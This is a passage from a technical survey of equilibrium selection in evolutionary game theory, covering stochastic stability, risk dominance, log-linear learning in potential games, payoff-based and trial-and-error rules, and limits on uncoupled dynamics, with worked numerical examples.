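or about one to a hundred million at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At that noise level the population takes about a million revisions on average to get from A to B, and about a hundred trillion to get back. With 100 players the two counts rise to 34 and 67 mistakes, and the population will keep whichever convention it starts with for longer than anyone could watch.

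Young's adaptive play model leads to the same comparison. In each period, two people from a large population play the game once, one in each role. Each looks at a random sample of, say, 12 of the last 36 games and chooses a best reply to what people in the other role did in them. The state is the record of the last 36 games, and a convention is a record in which everyone chose the same action. To leave the A convention, four people in the same role must play B by mistake within a short time. Someone in the other role may then draw a sample of eight As and four Bs and reply with B. If enough later players draw such samples, B takes over. Moving from the B convention back to A takes eight mistakes.

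### Risk dominance

Write $a$ and $d$ for what each player gets at (A,A) and (B,B), $b$ for the payoff of a lone A player and $c$ for that of a lone B player. The share of A players at which the two actions are equally good is

$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

In a population of $N$, leaving B takes about $Nx^*$ mistakes and leaving A takes about $N(1-x^*)$. If the population is large enough for rounding not to matter, B is selected when $x^* > 1/2$, which means

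$$d - b > a - c.$$

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium with this property risk-dominant. A player who deviates alone from (B,B) loses 4, while one who deviates alone from (A,A) loses 2. Equivalently, B is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, since B earns 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for A.

The condition depends only on what a player loses by switching alone. It leaves out the effects that players have on each other, which count toward welfare. Suppose every player gets a bonus of 10 whenever its opponent plays A. (A,A) then gives each player 15, a lone B player gets 13, and the other two payoffs stay the same. Each player now gets almost four times as much at (A,A) as at (B,B). But a player's own action doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus, so its best replies don't change, the threshold is still two thirds, and the population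 still settles on B.

### If the error rate depends on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that such results depend on assuming a uniform error rate. In their example, players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If their actions differ, the player choosing the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. With uniform errors, the population settles on the second action. But if errors represent experiments, it is hard to see why players would experiment as often when everyone is already getting 8, the highest payoff in the game. Bergin and Lipman let the error rate be $\varepsilon^\alpha$ in the states from which the population would return to the efficient convention, and $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. In a large population, any $\alpha$ above 3/2 then leads the population to settle on the first action instead.

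In the game with twelve players, the four mistakes that lead away from A would have a total resistance of $4\alpha$, compared with 8 for the return to A. The efficient convention is selected if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this requires players at A to make mistakes less than once in 10,000 revisions, while players at B make them once in 100.

Bergin and Lipman's general theorem covers any finite chain without noise and any continuous model of how mistakes move it between states, provided the model lets the chain get from every state to every other. Every stationary distribution of the chain without noise is the limit of stationary distributions with noise, for some choice of error rates that go to zero. A suitable choice can therefore produce any mixture of strict equilibria, not just select one. For example, if the two-state chain leaves X with probability $3\delta$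 and Y with probability $\delta$, it spends a quarter of its time in X however small $\delta$ is, and other ratios produce other shares. For larger chains, they use a fixed-point argument to show that varying the relative error rates still produces every possible division of time.

They acknowledge that their objection is limited, because multiplying error rates by constants leaves the resistances unchanged. The selection can be overturned only if some error rates vanish faster than others.

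Whether small errors select an inefficient convention depends on why players make them. Bergin and Lipman list several possibilities. Players may experiment less when they earn a lot or have long experience, miscalculate more often in complicated situations, or take more care to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoffs more. Mistakes may also be pure noise, with the same rate everywhere. Bergin and Lipman argue that nobody can rule out any of these views without a model of why mistakes happen.

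Two of these accounts differ on whether mistakes are rarer at A or at B in the twelve-player game. Mistakes are rarer at A, where everyone gets 5, if high earners experiment less, but rarer at B if players avoid mistakes that reduce their payoff more, because the first mistake loses a player 4 at B and only 2 at A.

Economists have responded to the objection by deriving error rates from an account of behaviour, most often following the second idea. Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff the player loses by making it. The four mistakes away from A carry losses of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for a total resistance of 5, and the eight mistakes away from B add up to 18. Another derivation treats an apparent mistake as the best reply of someone whose tastes differ slightly from the payoffs in the table. If these differences follow a normal distribution with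 a small spread, the resistance of a mistake grows with the square of the loss, and the totals are 7.5 for leaving A and 51 for leaving B. Both derivations give a definite prediction, which answers the objection, but they favour the inefficient convention even more strongly than uniform mistakes do, because they too depend only on what a player loses by switching alone.

### Copying successful players

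In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) kept the small chance of random experiments but changed how players adjust. Their players meet in random pairs and move towards the action that has actually earned more on average. As experiments become rare, the population settles on the efficient equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one.

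Suppose all twelve players play B and two of them switch to A by mistake. With probability 1/11 the two meet each other, and each gets 5 while everyone else gets 4. The others see that A earned more and may all copy it. Leaving B therefore takes only two mistakes and a lucky pairing. The pairing adds no resistance because its probability does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

Leaving A takes four mistakes. With three B players, the worst case for A is that each of them meets an A player. The B players then average 3, but the nine A players average 3.33, since six of them get 5. With four B players, if each again meets an A player, the A average falls to 2.5, and players may copy B. Since leaving B takes only two mistakes, the efficient convention is selected. In larger populations, the number of mistakes needed to leave A grows to about two sevenths of the population, while leaving B still takes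 two.

This result depends on random pairing as well as imitation, because random pairing occasionally lets a few A players get the benefits of the new convention before most of the population has joined it. If every player met all eleven others in each round, two A players would average less than 0.5, because each would get nothing from ten opponents, and nobody would copy them. It would take nine A players for A to do better than B, so the population would settle on B again.

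### Players who like risk

The efficient convention loses under best replies partly because A is a gamble, with a payoff of 5 or nothing, while B brings at least 3. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, asked what happens if players are not neutral towards such risks. Their players value a random payoff $R$ at

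$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

which is roughly its average plus $\beta/2$ times its variance. A positive $\beta$ describes a player who likes risk and a negative one a player who dislikes it. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average.

In coordination games where one equilibrium has the higher payoffs and the other has the better worst case, there is provably a critical value of $\beta$. A large enough population selects the equilibrium with the higher payoffs when $\beta$ is above this value, and the safer one when $\beta$ is below it. This holds for both uniform mistakes and logit errors, although the critical value can differ between them. If one equilibrium has both the higher payoffs and the better worst case, the population selects it whatever the players' attitude to risk.

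In the game with payoffs 5 and 4, the critical value of $\beta$ for uniform mistakes is about 0.38. A player with that $\beta$ values a coin toss between 5 and 0 as much as a certain 3.55, although the toss averages 2.5. Efficiency therefore requires a strong taste for risk in this game.

A population with mixed attitudes to risk can do worse than it would under either convention. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, consider 100 players who get 4 each when they match on A and 2 each when they match on B. When two players mismatch, the one playing A gets 0 and the one playing B gets 3. Thirty players like risk and prefer A once three people play it, while the other seventy dislike risk and prefer A only once 88 people do. This adds a third recurrence class to the two conventions, a split state in which the first group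 plays A and the second plays B.

| From | To | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All B | Split | 3 |
| Split | All B | 28 |
| All A | Split | 13 |
| Split | All A | 58 |

The minimum resistance of a tree rooted at the split state is 16, compared with 41 for all B and 61 for all A, so only the split state is stochastically stable. Its average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 when everyone plays B and 4 when everyone plays A.

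The same paper examines whether a designer could steer the population to A by making some players risk-seeking. If all 100 players are initially risk-neutral, their threshold is two thirds, as in the game with twelve players, and the designer has to change 34 of them. Once those 34 play A, it takes 33 more mistakes to move the rest to A, while leaving A takes 34. Making a smaller group more strongly risk-seeking does not help. With 20 such players, the population ends up in the split state with an average payoff of 1.92, which is worse than before the intervention.

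### What payoff-based players can use

Imitation requires knowing what others earn, and playing a best reply, whether or not the player likes risk, requires knowing the payoff table and the share of the population choosing each action. A payoff-based player has none of this information, but it knows its own payoff and can experiment less often when it earns more. Its error rate then depends on the level of its payoff, including the part that comes from other players' actions, and not just on how much it would lose by switching.

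Bergin and Lipman's theorem is compatible with such a rule but does not guarantee that one exists, because it allows error rates to depend on the whole state of the population. A simple version fails in the twelve-player game. If a mistake by a player who earns $u$ on average has resistance $u$, the four mistakes needed to leave A have a total resistance of 17.5, and the eight needed to leave B have 29.7. Mistakes initially have higher resistance at A, but B is still selected because leaving it takes twice as many mistakes. For error rates to produce efficiency in every such game, the differences in payoffs must outweigh the differences in the number of mistakes.

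## Log-linear learning and games with a potential

The probability of a logit error depends only on how much a player loses by switching alone. In a potential game, whenever one player switches, the change in a single function shared by all players equals what that player gains or loses. If players revise one at a time with logit probabilities, they spend most of their time at joint actions that maximize this function, even if other joint actions give higher welfare. An engineer who designs the payoffs can try to make the function equal to welfare.

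### The rule and its long-run distribution

Lawrence Blume introduced log-linear learning in 1993. In each round, chance picks one of the $n$ players, all with equal probability, and the others repeat their last actions. The chosen player $i$ knows what each of its actions would pay against the others' current actions, written $a_{-i}$. It plays action $b$ with probability

$$p_i(b) = \frac{e^{U_i(b,\,a_{-i})/T}}{\sum_c e^{U_i(c,\,a_{-i})/T}}.$$

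$T$ is called the temperature, a term from statistical physics. The player chooses almost at random when $T$ is high and nearly always plays a best reply when $T$ is low. If the column player in the prisoner's dilemma plays A, the row player gets 4/5 from B and 3/4 from A, so it chooses B with probability 0.62 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.993 at $T = 0.01$.

In log-linear learning, a player responds only to the others' latest actions. According to *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023), experiments suggest that people behave more like this than like fictitious play, in which players respond to how often the others have chosen each action.

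A game is a potential game if there is a function $\phi$ of the joint action such that, whenever one player $i$ switches and moves the group from $a$ to $a'$,

$$U_i(a') - U_i(a) = \phi(a') - \phi(a).$$

The prisoner's dilemma has a potential $\phi$. Only differences in $\phi$ matter, so we can set it to 0 at (A,A). Either player gains 0.05 by switching to B, which gives $\phi = 0.05$ at (B,A) and (A,B). The other player then gains 1/3 by switching too, so $\phi$ is about 0.383 at (B,B). Both routes from (A,A) to (B,B) give the same total, as a potential requires. Many games have no potential because different routes between the same two joint actions give different totals.

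In a potential game, log-linear learning has the stationary distribution

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\phi(a)/T}}{\sum_{c} e^{\phi(c)/T}},$$

known in physics as the Gibbs distribution. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, point out that one can verify it by checking detailed balance, the condition that the chain moves from $a$ to $a'$ as often as it moves back. Suppose that $a$ and $a'$ differ only in player $i$'s action. The two transition probabilities are

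$$P_{aa'} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{e^{U_i(a')/T}}{Z}, \qquad P_{a'a} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{e^{U_i(a)/T}}{Z}.$$

The denominator $Z$ is the same in both, because it depends only on what the other players are doing. Dividing gives

$$\frac{P_{aa'}}{P_{a'a}} = e^{[U_i(a')-U_i(a)]/T} = e^{[\phi(a')-\phi(a)]/T} = \frac{\mu(a')}{\mu(a)},$$

and therefore $\mu(a)P_{aa'} = \mu(a')P_{a'a}$. If $a$ and $a'$ differ in the actions of two or more players, both sides are zero. Summing over all $a$ gives

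$$\sum_a \mu(a) P_{aa'} = \mu(a') \sum_a P_{a'a} = \mu(a'),$$

so another round leaves $\mu$ unchanged. The chain can reach every joint action and can also stay where it is, so this is its only stationary distribution.

In the prisoner's dilemma the long-run shares are:

| Joint action | Potential | Share at $T = 0.1$ | Share at $T = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| (A,B) and (B,A) together | 0.05 each | 6.5% | 0.25% |
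| (B,B) | 0.383 | 91.5% | 99.7% |

As the temperature falls, the players choose best replies more often, but their average welfare falls. Two players choosing at random would have an average welfare of 0.94. At $T = 0.1$ the average is 0.69, and as $T \to 0$ it approaches 2/3, the lowest welfare in the game.

The coordination game with payoffs 5 and 4 also has a potential. With two players, the potential is 0 at (A,A), −2 at the two mismatches and 2 at (B,B), so log-linear learning again selects the inefficient equilibrium. In symmetric two-player coordination games with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger potential.

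Potential and welfare also differ in traffic. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, compares them for drivers who each want to minimise their own delay. Suppose ten drivers choose between a road that always takes 12 minutes and one that takes as many minutes as it has cars. A driver on the first road always saves at least two minutes by switching, so log-linear learning puts all ten on the second road nearly all the time. Each then drives for 10 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes. The smallest possible total is 84 minutes, with six drivers on the second road and four on the first.

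### Making welfare the potential

The simplest remedy is to give every player the group's welfare $W$ as its payoff. The potential is then $W$, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two players play (A,A) 99.8 per cent of the time at $T = 0.1$.

Marginal contributions, like those of the wind turbines, have the same effect. In a general game, a default action for each player takes the place of switching a turbine off:

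$$M_i(a) = W(a) - W(\text{default}_i,\, a_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term does not depend on player $i$'s own action, so switching alone changes $M_i$ by exactly as much as it changes $W$. With B as the default, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.133, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0.133 | 0, 0 |

A is now the better action whatever the other player does. These payoffs are signals for the learning rule and need not add up to the group's welfare. At (A,A) they add up to 1.4, although welfare is 1.5.

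A toll can do the same job in the road example. Each car on the second road adds a minute to the trip of every other car there. Suppose each driver pays a toll equivalent to the total delay they cause the others. A driver who shares the road with five others then counts $6 + 5 = 11$ minutes and stays, while a seventh would count $7 + 6 = 13$ and prefer the 12-minute road. Six drivers therefore use the second road, which minimizes the total delay. In *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) also use tolls to make a central objective an equilibrium of a congestion game. They warn that inferior equilibria may remain, so the choice of learning rule still matters.

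Redesigned payoffs require more information than the original ones. To give every player the group's welfare as its payoff, someone has to collect all the payoffs in each round and send out the total. Marginal contributions usually require a model as well, as they do in the wind farm. Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018) explain in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* that log-linear learning also requires a player to know the payoffs of all its actions, including those it has never played. If its payoff is the group's welfare, it must know how each of its actions would change the total.

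### From the explicit distribution to resistances

The Gibbs formula relies on players who revise one at a time, can choose any action and know the payoff each would give. The formula may fail if any of these conditions changes. Marden and Shamma (2012) did not seek an explicit distribution in *Revisiting log-linear learning* and asked only whether the joint actions with the largest potential remain the stochastically stable ones.

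To use Young's theorem, set $\varepsilon = e^{-1/T}$, which is about 0.00005 at $T = 0.1$. Let $V_i(a_{-i})$ be the payoff from player $i$'s best reply. Multiplying the top and bottom of the logit formula by $e^{-V_i/T}$ turns the probability that the chain moves to $b$ into

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\varepsilon^{\,V_i(a_{-i}) - U_i(b,\,a_{-i})}}{\sum_c \varepsilon^{\,V_i(a_{-i}) - U_i(c,\,a_{-i})}}.$$

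As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the sum in the denominator approaches the number of best replies. The resistance of the move is therefore the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in the numerator, which is the payoff from a best reply minus the payoff from the chosen action.

Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux, in *Rules for Computing Resistance of Transitions of Learning Algorithms in Games*, retrace the rest of Marden and Shamma's proof, which works by reversing paths. When player $i$ moves the group from $a$ to $a'$, the resistance is $V_i - U_i(a')$, and for the move back it is $V_i - U_i(a)$. The best-reply payoff $V_i$ is the same in both and cancels, so the difference is $U_i(a) - U_i(a')$, or $\phi(a) - \phi(a')$. Along a path from $a^0$ to $a^m$ the intermediate potentials cancel too:

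$$r(\text{path}) - r(\text{reversed path}) = \phi(a^0) - \phi(a^m).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, the route from (A,A) through (B,A) to (B,B) has resistance 0, because each step is a best reply. The reverse route has resistance $1/3 + 0.05$, which equals the difference in potential between the two outcomes.

Now take a tree of least resistance whose root $a$ does not maximize the potential, and let $a^*$ be a joint action that does. The tree contains a path from $a^*$ to $a$. Reversing this path produces a tree rooted at $a^*$ and changes the total resistance by $\phi(a) - \phi(a^*)$, which is negative. So $a$ cannot be stochastically stable.

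### Players with restricted moves

A robot can often move only to a neighbouring position, so its present action limits its next one. Shamma's slides contain an example in which ordinary log-linear learning then selects the wrong joint action. Two players share the same payoff:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The column player cannot move directly between L and R. Getting from (D,L) to (U,R) has resistance 10, because the row player gives up 10 by switching to U and the column player can then move through M to R without resistance. In the other direction, the column player gives up 9 by moving from R to M and another 9 by moving from M to L, since it could have returned to R for a payoff of 9. The total resistance is 18, so (U,R) is stable, although (D,L) has a higher payoff. Without the restriction, the column player could move directly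 from R to L with resistance 9, and (D,L) would be stable.

The path-reversal argument fails here because the best available payoff differs between a move and its reverse. The column player compares L with M when at L, but compares L, M and R when at M.

Binary log-linear learning removes the asymmetry. The chosen player draws one of its available actions at random and compares only that action with its current one, using the logit formula for two options. The resistance of a move from $a$ to $a'$ becomes

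$$\max\{U_i(a),\, U_i(a')\} - U_i(a').$$

The maximum is the same for the reverse move, so the reversal argument applies again. Moving from M to L while the row player plays U now has resistance 0, since both actions give a payoff of 0. Moving from (U,R) to (D,L) has a total resistance of 9, and (D,L) is stable.

*Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi, 2014) requires that the restrictions let a player get from any action to any other in some number of steps and undo every step. The paper also studies robots whose radio links sometimes fail, so that a robot must estimate its payoff without hearing from all the others that affect it. The estimation errors change the resistances and can change the stable joint action, but the designer can keep the probability of the potential maximisers as high as desired if the links are reliable enough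 and the temperature is suitable.

### Revision timing and payoff scales

If several players revise in the same round, each responds to the others' previous actions, and a joint action that is not an equilibrium can be stochastically stable. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, discuss a small potential game where this happens. Both players get 0 if both choose B, and 1 otherwise. At (A,A) each is indifferent between the two actions, so if both revise at once, they may both switch to B without resistance. From (B,B) either can switch back to A without resistance. All four joint actions are therefore stochastically stable, including (B,B), which is not an equilibrium. If players revise one at a time, (B,B) is not stochastically stable.

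Alós-Ferrer and Netzer had studied arbitrary revision timing earlier, in *The logit-response dynamics* (2010). They give each simultaneous move a resistance equal to the sum of the revising players' shortfalls, and find the stable states by comparing trees as usual. They also claimed that play settles on Nash equilibria, whatever the timing, in a class of games that includes this one. The 2016 paper corrects that theorem, which needed a further condition such as unique best replies.

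A weaker result holds for weakly acyclic games, in which a sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads from every joint action to a strict equilibrium. As long as every player sometimes revises alone, only strict equilibria are stochastically stable. The proof starts from a tree whose root is not a strict equilibrium and adds a path of best replies from the root to a strict equilibrium. The new arrows have no resistance. Removing the old arrow out of each later state on the path makes the strict equilibrium the new root. Its old arrow had positive resistance, so the new tree has lower total resistance. This argument does not determine which strict equilibrium the players reach.

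Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove in *Robust stochastic stability* that the timing of revisions does not affect which outcome is selected in symmetric two-action games where each action becomes more attractive as more players choose it. Coordination games belong to this class, so if the efficient convention is not selected in one of them, changing the order in which players revise will not cause it to be selected.

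The selection also depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. Suppose both players get 3 at (A,A), 4 at (B,B), 2 if only the row player chooses A and 0 if only the column player does. The lowest resistance is 1 for leaving (A,A) and 2 for leaving (B,B), so (B,B) is stable. Dividing the row player's payoffs by four doesn't change either player's ranking of the joint actions, but it makes the row player more likely to choose an action that lowers its payoff. The lowest resistance is then 0.75 for leaving (A,A) and 0.5 for leaving (B,B), so (A,A) is stable, although (B,B) still has the larger welfare. Lowering the row player's temperature by the same factor would undo the change.

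After the rescaling, a single function still ranks each player's unilateral moves, but its changes are proportional to the payoff changes instead of equal to them. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) show that selection of potential maximisers can then fail. *Log-linear dynamics and local potential* proves a selection result for games with a *local potential*, a looser notion that covers more games. The maximiser of the local potential is stochastically stable if the payoffs or the local potential is supermodular, which means roughly that higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. A counterexample shows that the result can fail without this condition.

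### Learning from payoffs alone

A player who cannot calculate the payoff of an untried action can try it and see. Marden and Shamma's payoff-based version of log-linear learning requires each player to remember its last two actions, the payoffs they brought and whether it has just experimented:

1. A player who did not experiment in the previous round experiments with probability $\varepsilon^m$, drawing one of its actions at random. Otherwise it repeats its action.
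2. After an experiment, the player compares the payoff it received with its payoff in the round before.
3. In the next round it plays either the trial action or the earlier one, with logit probabilities based on those two payoffs. It does not experiment in that round.

If only one player experiments, it gets the same information as in binary log-linear learning. If two experiment together, each attributes to its own action a change that the other may have caused. The exponent $m$ keeps such coincidences rare. Without experiments nothing changes, so every joint action is a recurrence class. Leaving it has resistance at least $m$, or at least $2m$ if two players experiment together. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any $m$ above 2 keeps these double experiments out of the minimum-resistance trees. Replacing a double experiment with two single ones adds at most 2 to the total resistance for accepting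 worse payoffs, and removes at least $m$ because the intermediate state no longer needs its old outgoing edge.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player at (A,A) who tries B sees its payoff rise from 0.75 to 0.8, and keeping B adds no further resistance. At (B,B), a player who tries A sees its payoff fall from 1/3 to 0, and keeping A adds 1/3 to the resistance. The stochastic potentials are $3m$ for (B,B), $3m + 0.333$ for (A,B) and (B,A), and $3m + 0.383$ for (A,A). The differences between them equal the differences in the game's potential, so (B,B) is again stable. To make (A,A) stable, the designer can broadcast the total payoff after each round and let both players use it in place of their own payoffs. With this broadcast, the players no longer need a model of the game.

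*Payoff-based Inhomogeneous Partially Irrational Play for Potential Game Theoretic Cooperative Control* (Goto, Hatanaka and Fujita, 2011) presents a similar rule that also works when players' moves are restricted. If a player's latest action gave a lower payoff than the one before, the player usually returns to the earlier action, but keeps the worse one with a probability of order $\varepsilon^\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the drop in payoff. The noise falls over time, and the probability that the group is at a potential maximiser approaches 1. In experiments, robots using the rule spread out to cover an area with obstacles and got close to the best arrangement, even though the game also had inferior equilibria.

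The proof requires the noise to fall very slowly. With $n$ players who can each reach any action in one step, $\varepsilon$ in round $t$ is $t^{-1/(2n)}$. For ten players, $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1 only after $10^{20}$ rounds. Maddux and colleagues bound the time that log-linear learning itself takes at a fixed temperature.

### Groups with a common payoff

When all players receive the same payoff, a much simpler payoff-based rule finds the optimum. Marden, Young and colleagues call it safe experimentation. Each player has a baseline action and remembers the highest payoff it has received. It plays the baseline with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. If the new payoff exceeds this maximum, the action it just played becomes its baseline.

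The proof does not need trees. In any round, all players may experiment at once and happen to hit an optimal joint action, with probability at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{|A_1|} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{|A_2|} \cdots \frac{\varepsilon}{|A_n|},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. Sooner or later they will play one. Since they share the payoff, they all see a new record in the same round and adopt their parts of the optimum together. Nothing can beat this record, so the baselines never change again, and the group plays the optimum in each later round with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

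If both players in the prisoner's dilemma receive the welfare as their payoff, they can improve step by step from (B,B) to (A,A), since welfare rises from 2/3 to 0.8 and then to 1.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they take about 300 rounds on average to reach (A,A), and afterwards they play it at least 98 per cent of the time.

With their original payoffs, the rule leads them to (B,B) instead. Eventually, the row player gets 4/5 by choosing B while the column player chooses A. It can never get a higher payoff, so B remains its baseline permanently, even after the column player switches. The same happens to the column player.

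Donmez and colleagues extend log-linear learning to teams whose common payoff also depends on a changing state, such as the positions of several robots. An action then affects both the current payoff and later states. Each player estimates the long-run value of every joint action in every state, and applies log-linear learning within each state as if these estimates were payoffs. The estimates change as the players learn, so the game changes too. Donmez and colleagues show that if the updates to the estimates become small enough over time, the game changes slowly enough for the players to adapt, and the team gets close to an efficient equilibrium. Each player has to see the others' actions, so the rule is not payoff-based.

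For players with different payoffs, the simple experimentation rule of Marden, Young and colleagues replaces the all-time record with a baseline payoff that can fall. A player that experiments adopts the new action only if its payoff exceeds the baseline. A player that does not experiment resets its baseline to its latest payoff, so the baseline does not stay at a high payoff that depended on what others were doing at the time. Marden and colleagues prove that in games where a sequence of individual improvements leads from every joint action to a pure Nash equilibrium, the players are at such an equilibrium in most rounds when $\varepsilon$ is small. The theorem does not determine which one they reach if there are several.

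## Trial-and-error rules that select the best Nash equilibrium

The experimentation rule of Marden, Young and colleagues can fail in games where individual improvements cycle, even if a pure equilibrium exists elsewhere. Young found a payoff-based rule that handles such cycles, and Pradelski and Young modified it to select the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Neither rule makes play converge to equilibrium, because no uncoupled rule can do so in general.

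### What uncoupled rules cannot achieve

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who adjust their probabilities of choosing each action smoothly and deterministically in continuous time. The process is uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustment depends only on everyone's current probabilities and its own payoff function. Each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed, meaning that players randomise and none can raise its average payoff by changing its probabilities. The process must return to this equilibrium at an exponential rate after any small disturbance. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that for certain families of games, no uncoupled process does this in every game in the family, even if the games are nearly identical.

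One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Each player gets about 1 if its action differs from the next player's and 0 if it matches, with player 1 following player 3. In the basic game's equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2. Player 1 has to keep player 3 indifferent between its actions, so a small change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability from 1/2 to some nearby $y$. The other two players' probabilities stay at 1/2. Player 1 must therefore keep its probability unchanged at $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$, the equilibrium of the changed game. Because its rule does not use player 3's payoffs, it must do the same at that point in the basic game.

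Hence nothing pulls player 1 back when it alone drifts away from 1/2, and the same holds for the other two players. All three diagonal entries in the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium are therefore zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero. This contradicts stability, which requires all of them to have negative real parts. The proof assumes only that players do not know each other's payoffs, so it holds whether or not they try to improve their own.

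*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) contains an impossibility result that holds regardless of what players know. In some games, no dynamics, in continuous or discrete time, has long-run behaviour that matches the set of Nash equilibria, or even the set of approximate ones.

Randomness helps if players can see each other's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, show that a fixed uncoupled rule that uses only the last round still cannot guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but a simple rule with two rounds of memory can. A player repeats its action if the joint action was the same in the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The players eventually play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, and then they repeat it forever.

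Simple rules may also fail in only a small share of games. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), if the number of players $n$ grows much faster than the number of actions per player, best replies with some inertia converge to a pure equilibrium in all but a fraction $e^{-cn}$ of the generic games that have one, where $c$ is a positive constant.

Both of these rules require players to know whether their current action is a best reply. A payoff-based player can find out only by trying other actions. Play never settles if the player keeps experimenting, but a player that stops may be stuck with an inferior action, since its payoffs are the same whether or not an untried action would bring more.

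Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no payoff-based rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. Babichenko (2010), the working paper of the same title, shows that no payoff-based rule with finite memory achieves even the weaker goal of making the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium converge to 1 in almost all such games. Both versions also show that payoff-based players can reach approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than a small given amount by switching alone.

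These theorems are consistent with a rule under which players experiment at a fixed low rate and are at an exact equilibrium 99 per cent of the time, and with another that keeps them there 99.9 per cent of the time.

Foster and Young had already designed such a rule, called regret testing, for two-player games. As Talebi describes it, each player chooses actions with the same probabilities for a long block of rounds and estimates the payoff each action would have given. If some action would have done better by more than a threshold, the player draws new probabilities at random. The method also finds mixed equilibria, but it needs blocks long enough for reliable estimates.

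### Four moods

Young's trial-and-error rule does not require players to form estimates. Each player remembers a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood. A player whose mood is content experiments with probability $\varepsilon$. As under the simpler experimentation rule, it adopts the new action and payoff as its baseline only if the new payoff is higher than its current baseline payoff.

Even when a content player has not experimented, its payoff can change because another player has switched actions. The content player then becomes hopeful or watchful and waits a round before reacting. The table shows how moods change when a player has played its baseline action.

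| Mood | Payoff below baseline | Payoff equal to baseline | Payoff above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | becomes watchful | stays content | becomes hopeful |
| **Hopeful** | becomes watchful | becomes content | becomes content and raises its baseline payoff |
| **Watchful** | becomes discontent | becomes content | becomes hopeful |

A discontent player picks an action at random in every round. After each round it may become content and adopt the action it just played and the resulting payoff as its new baseline. The probability that it does so can depend on the new payoff and the old baseline payoff, but remains bounded away from 0 and 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

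In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players are content at (B,B), with baseline payoffs of 1/3. The row player tries A, gets 0 and returns to B. This experiment raises the column player's payoff to 4/5, so the column player becomes hopeful and plays B again. In the next round it gets 1/3, its baseline payoff, and becomes content again, so the experiment has no lasting effect.

If the row player tries A in two consecutive rounds, the column player receives 4/5 both times and adopts it as the new baseline payoff. When the row player returns to B, the column player gets only 1/3 and becomes watchful, then discontent. The only other quick way out is for both players to try A in the same round, which takes them to (A,A). Both routes require two experiments.

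One experiment is enough to upset (A,A). If the row player tries B, it gets 4/5 instead of 3/4 and adopts B. The column player gets 0 instead of 3/4 and becomes watchful. In the next round it gets 0 again, becomes discontent and starts picking actions at random. When it picks B twice in a row, the row player gets 1/3 both times and becomes discontent too. Both then search until they settle on a joint action, possibly (B,B). At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an experiment upsets (A,A) after about 50 rounds on average, while (B,B) lasts about 3,300 rounds.

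The same contrast holds in general. No player gains by deviating alone from a pure equilibrium, so a single experimenter returns to its previous action, and everyone else becomes content again a round later. Without the waiting round, a content player would become discontent as soon as its payoff fell, and one experiment by another player could break up an equilibrium.

A group that stays at equilibria for a long time must also be able to find them, even when improvements run in a cycle. Young shows that the group can reach an equilibrium from any other state through a series of steps that each need at most one experiment. Either improvements lead directly to an equilibrium, or some player's improvement hurts another player, who becomes discontent. In an interdependent game, discontent can then spread to everyone. If a discontent player can only raise someone else's payoff, it may do so for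 two rounds and then switch back, so that the other player's payoff falls below the level it has come to expect. Once everyone is searching, they may all pick an equilibrium and settle there in a single round. For two-player games, Young proves the result without assuming interdependence.

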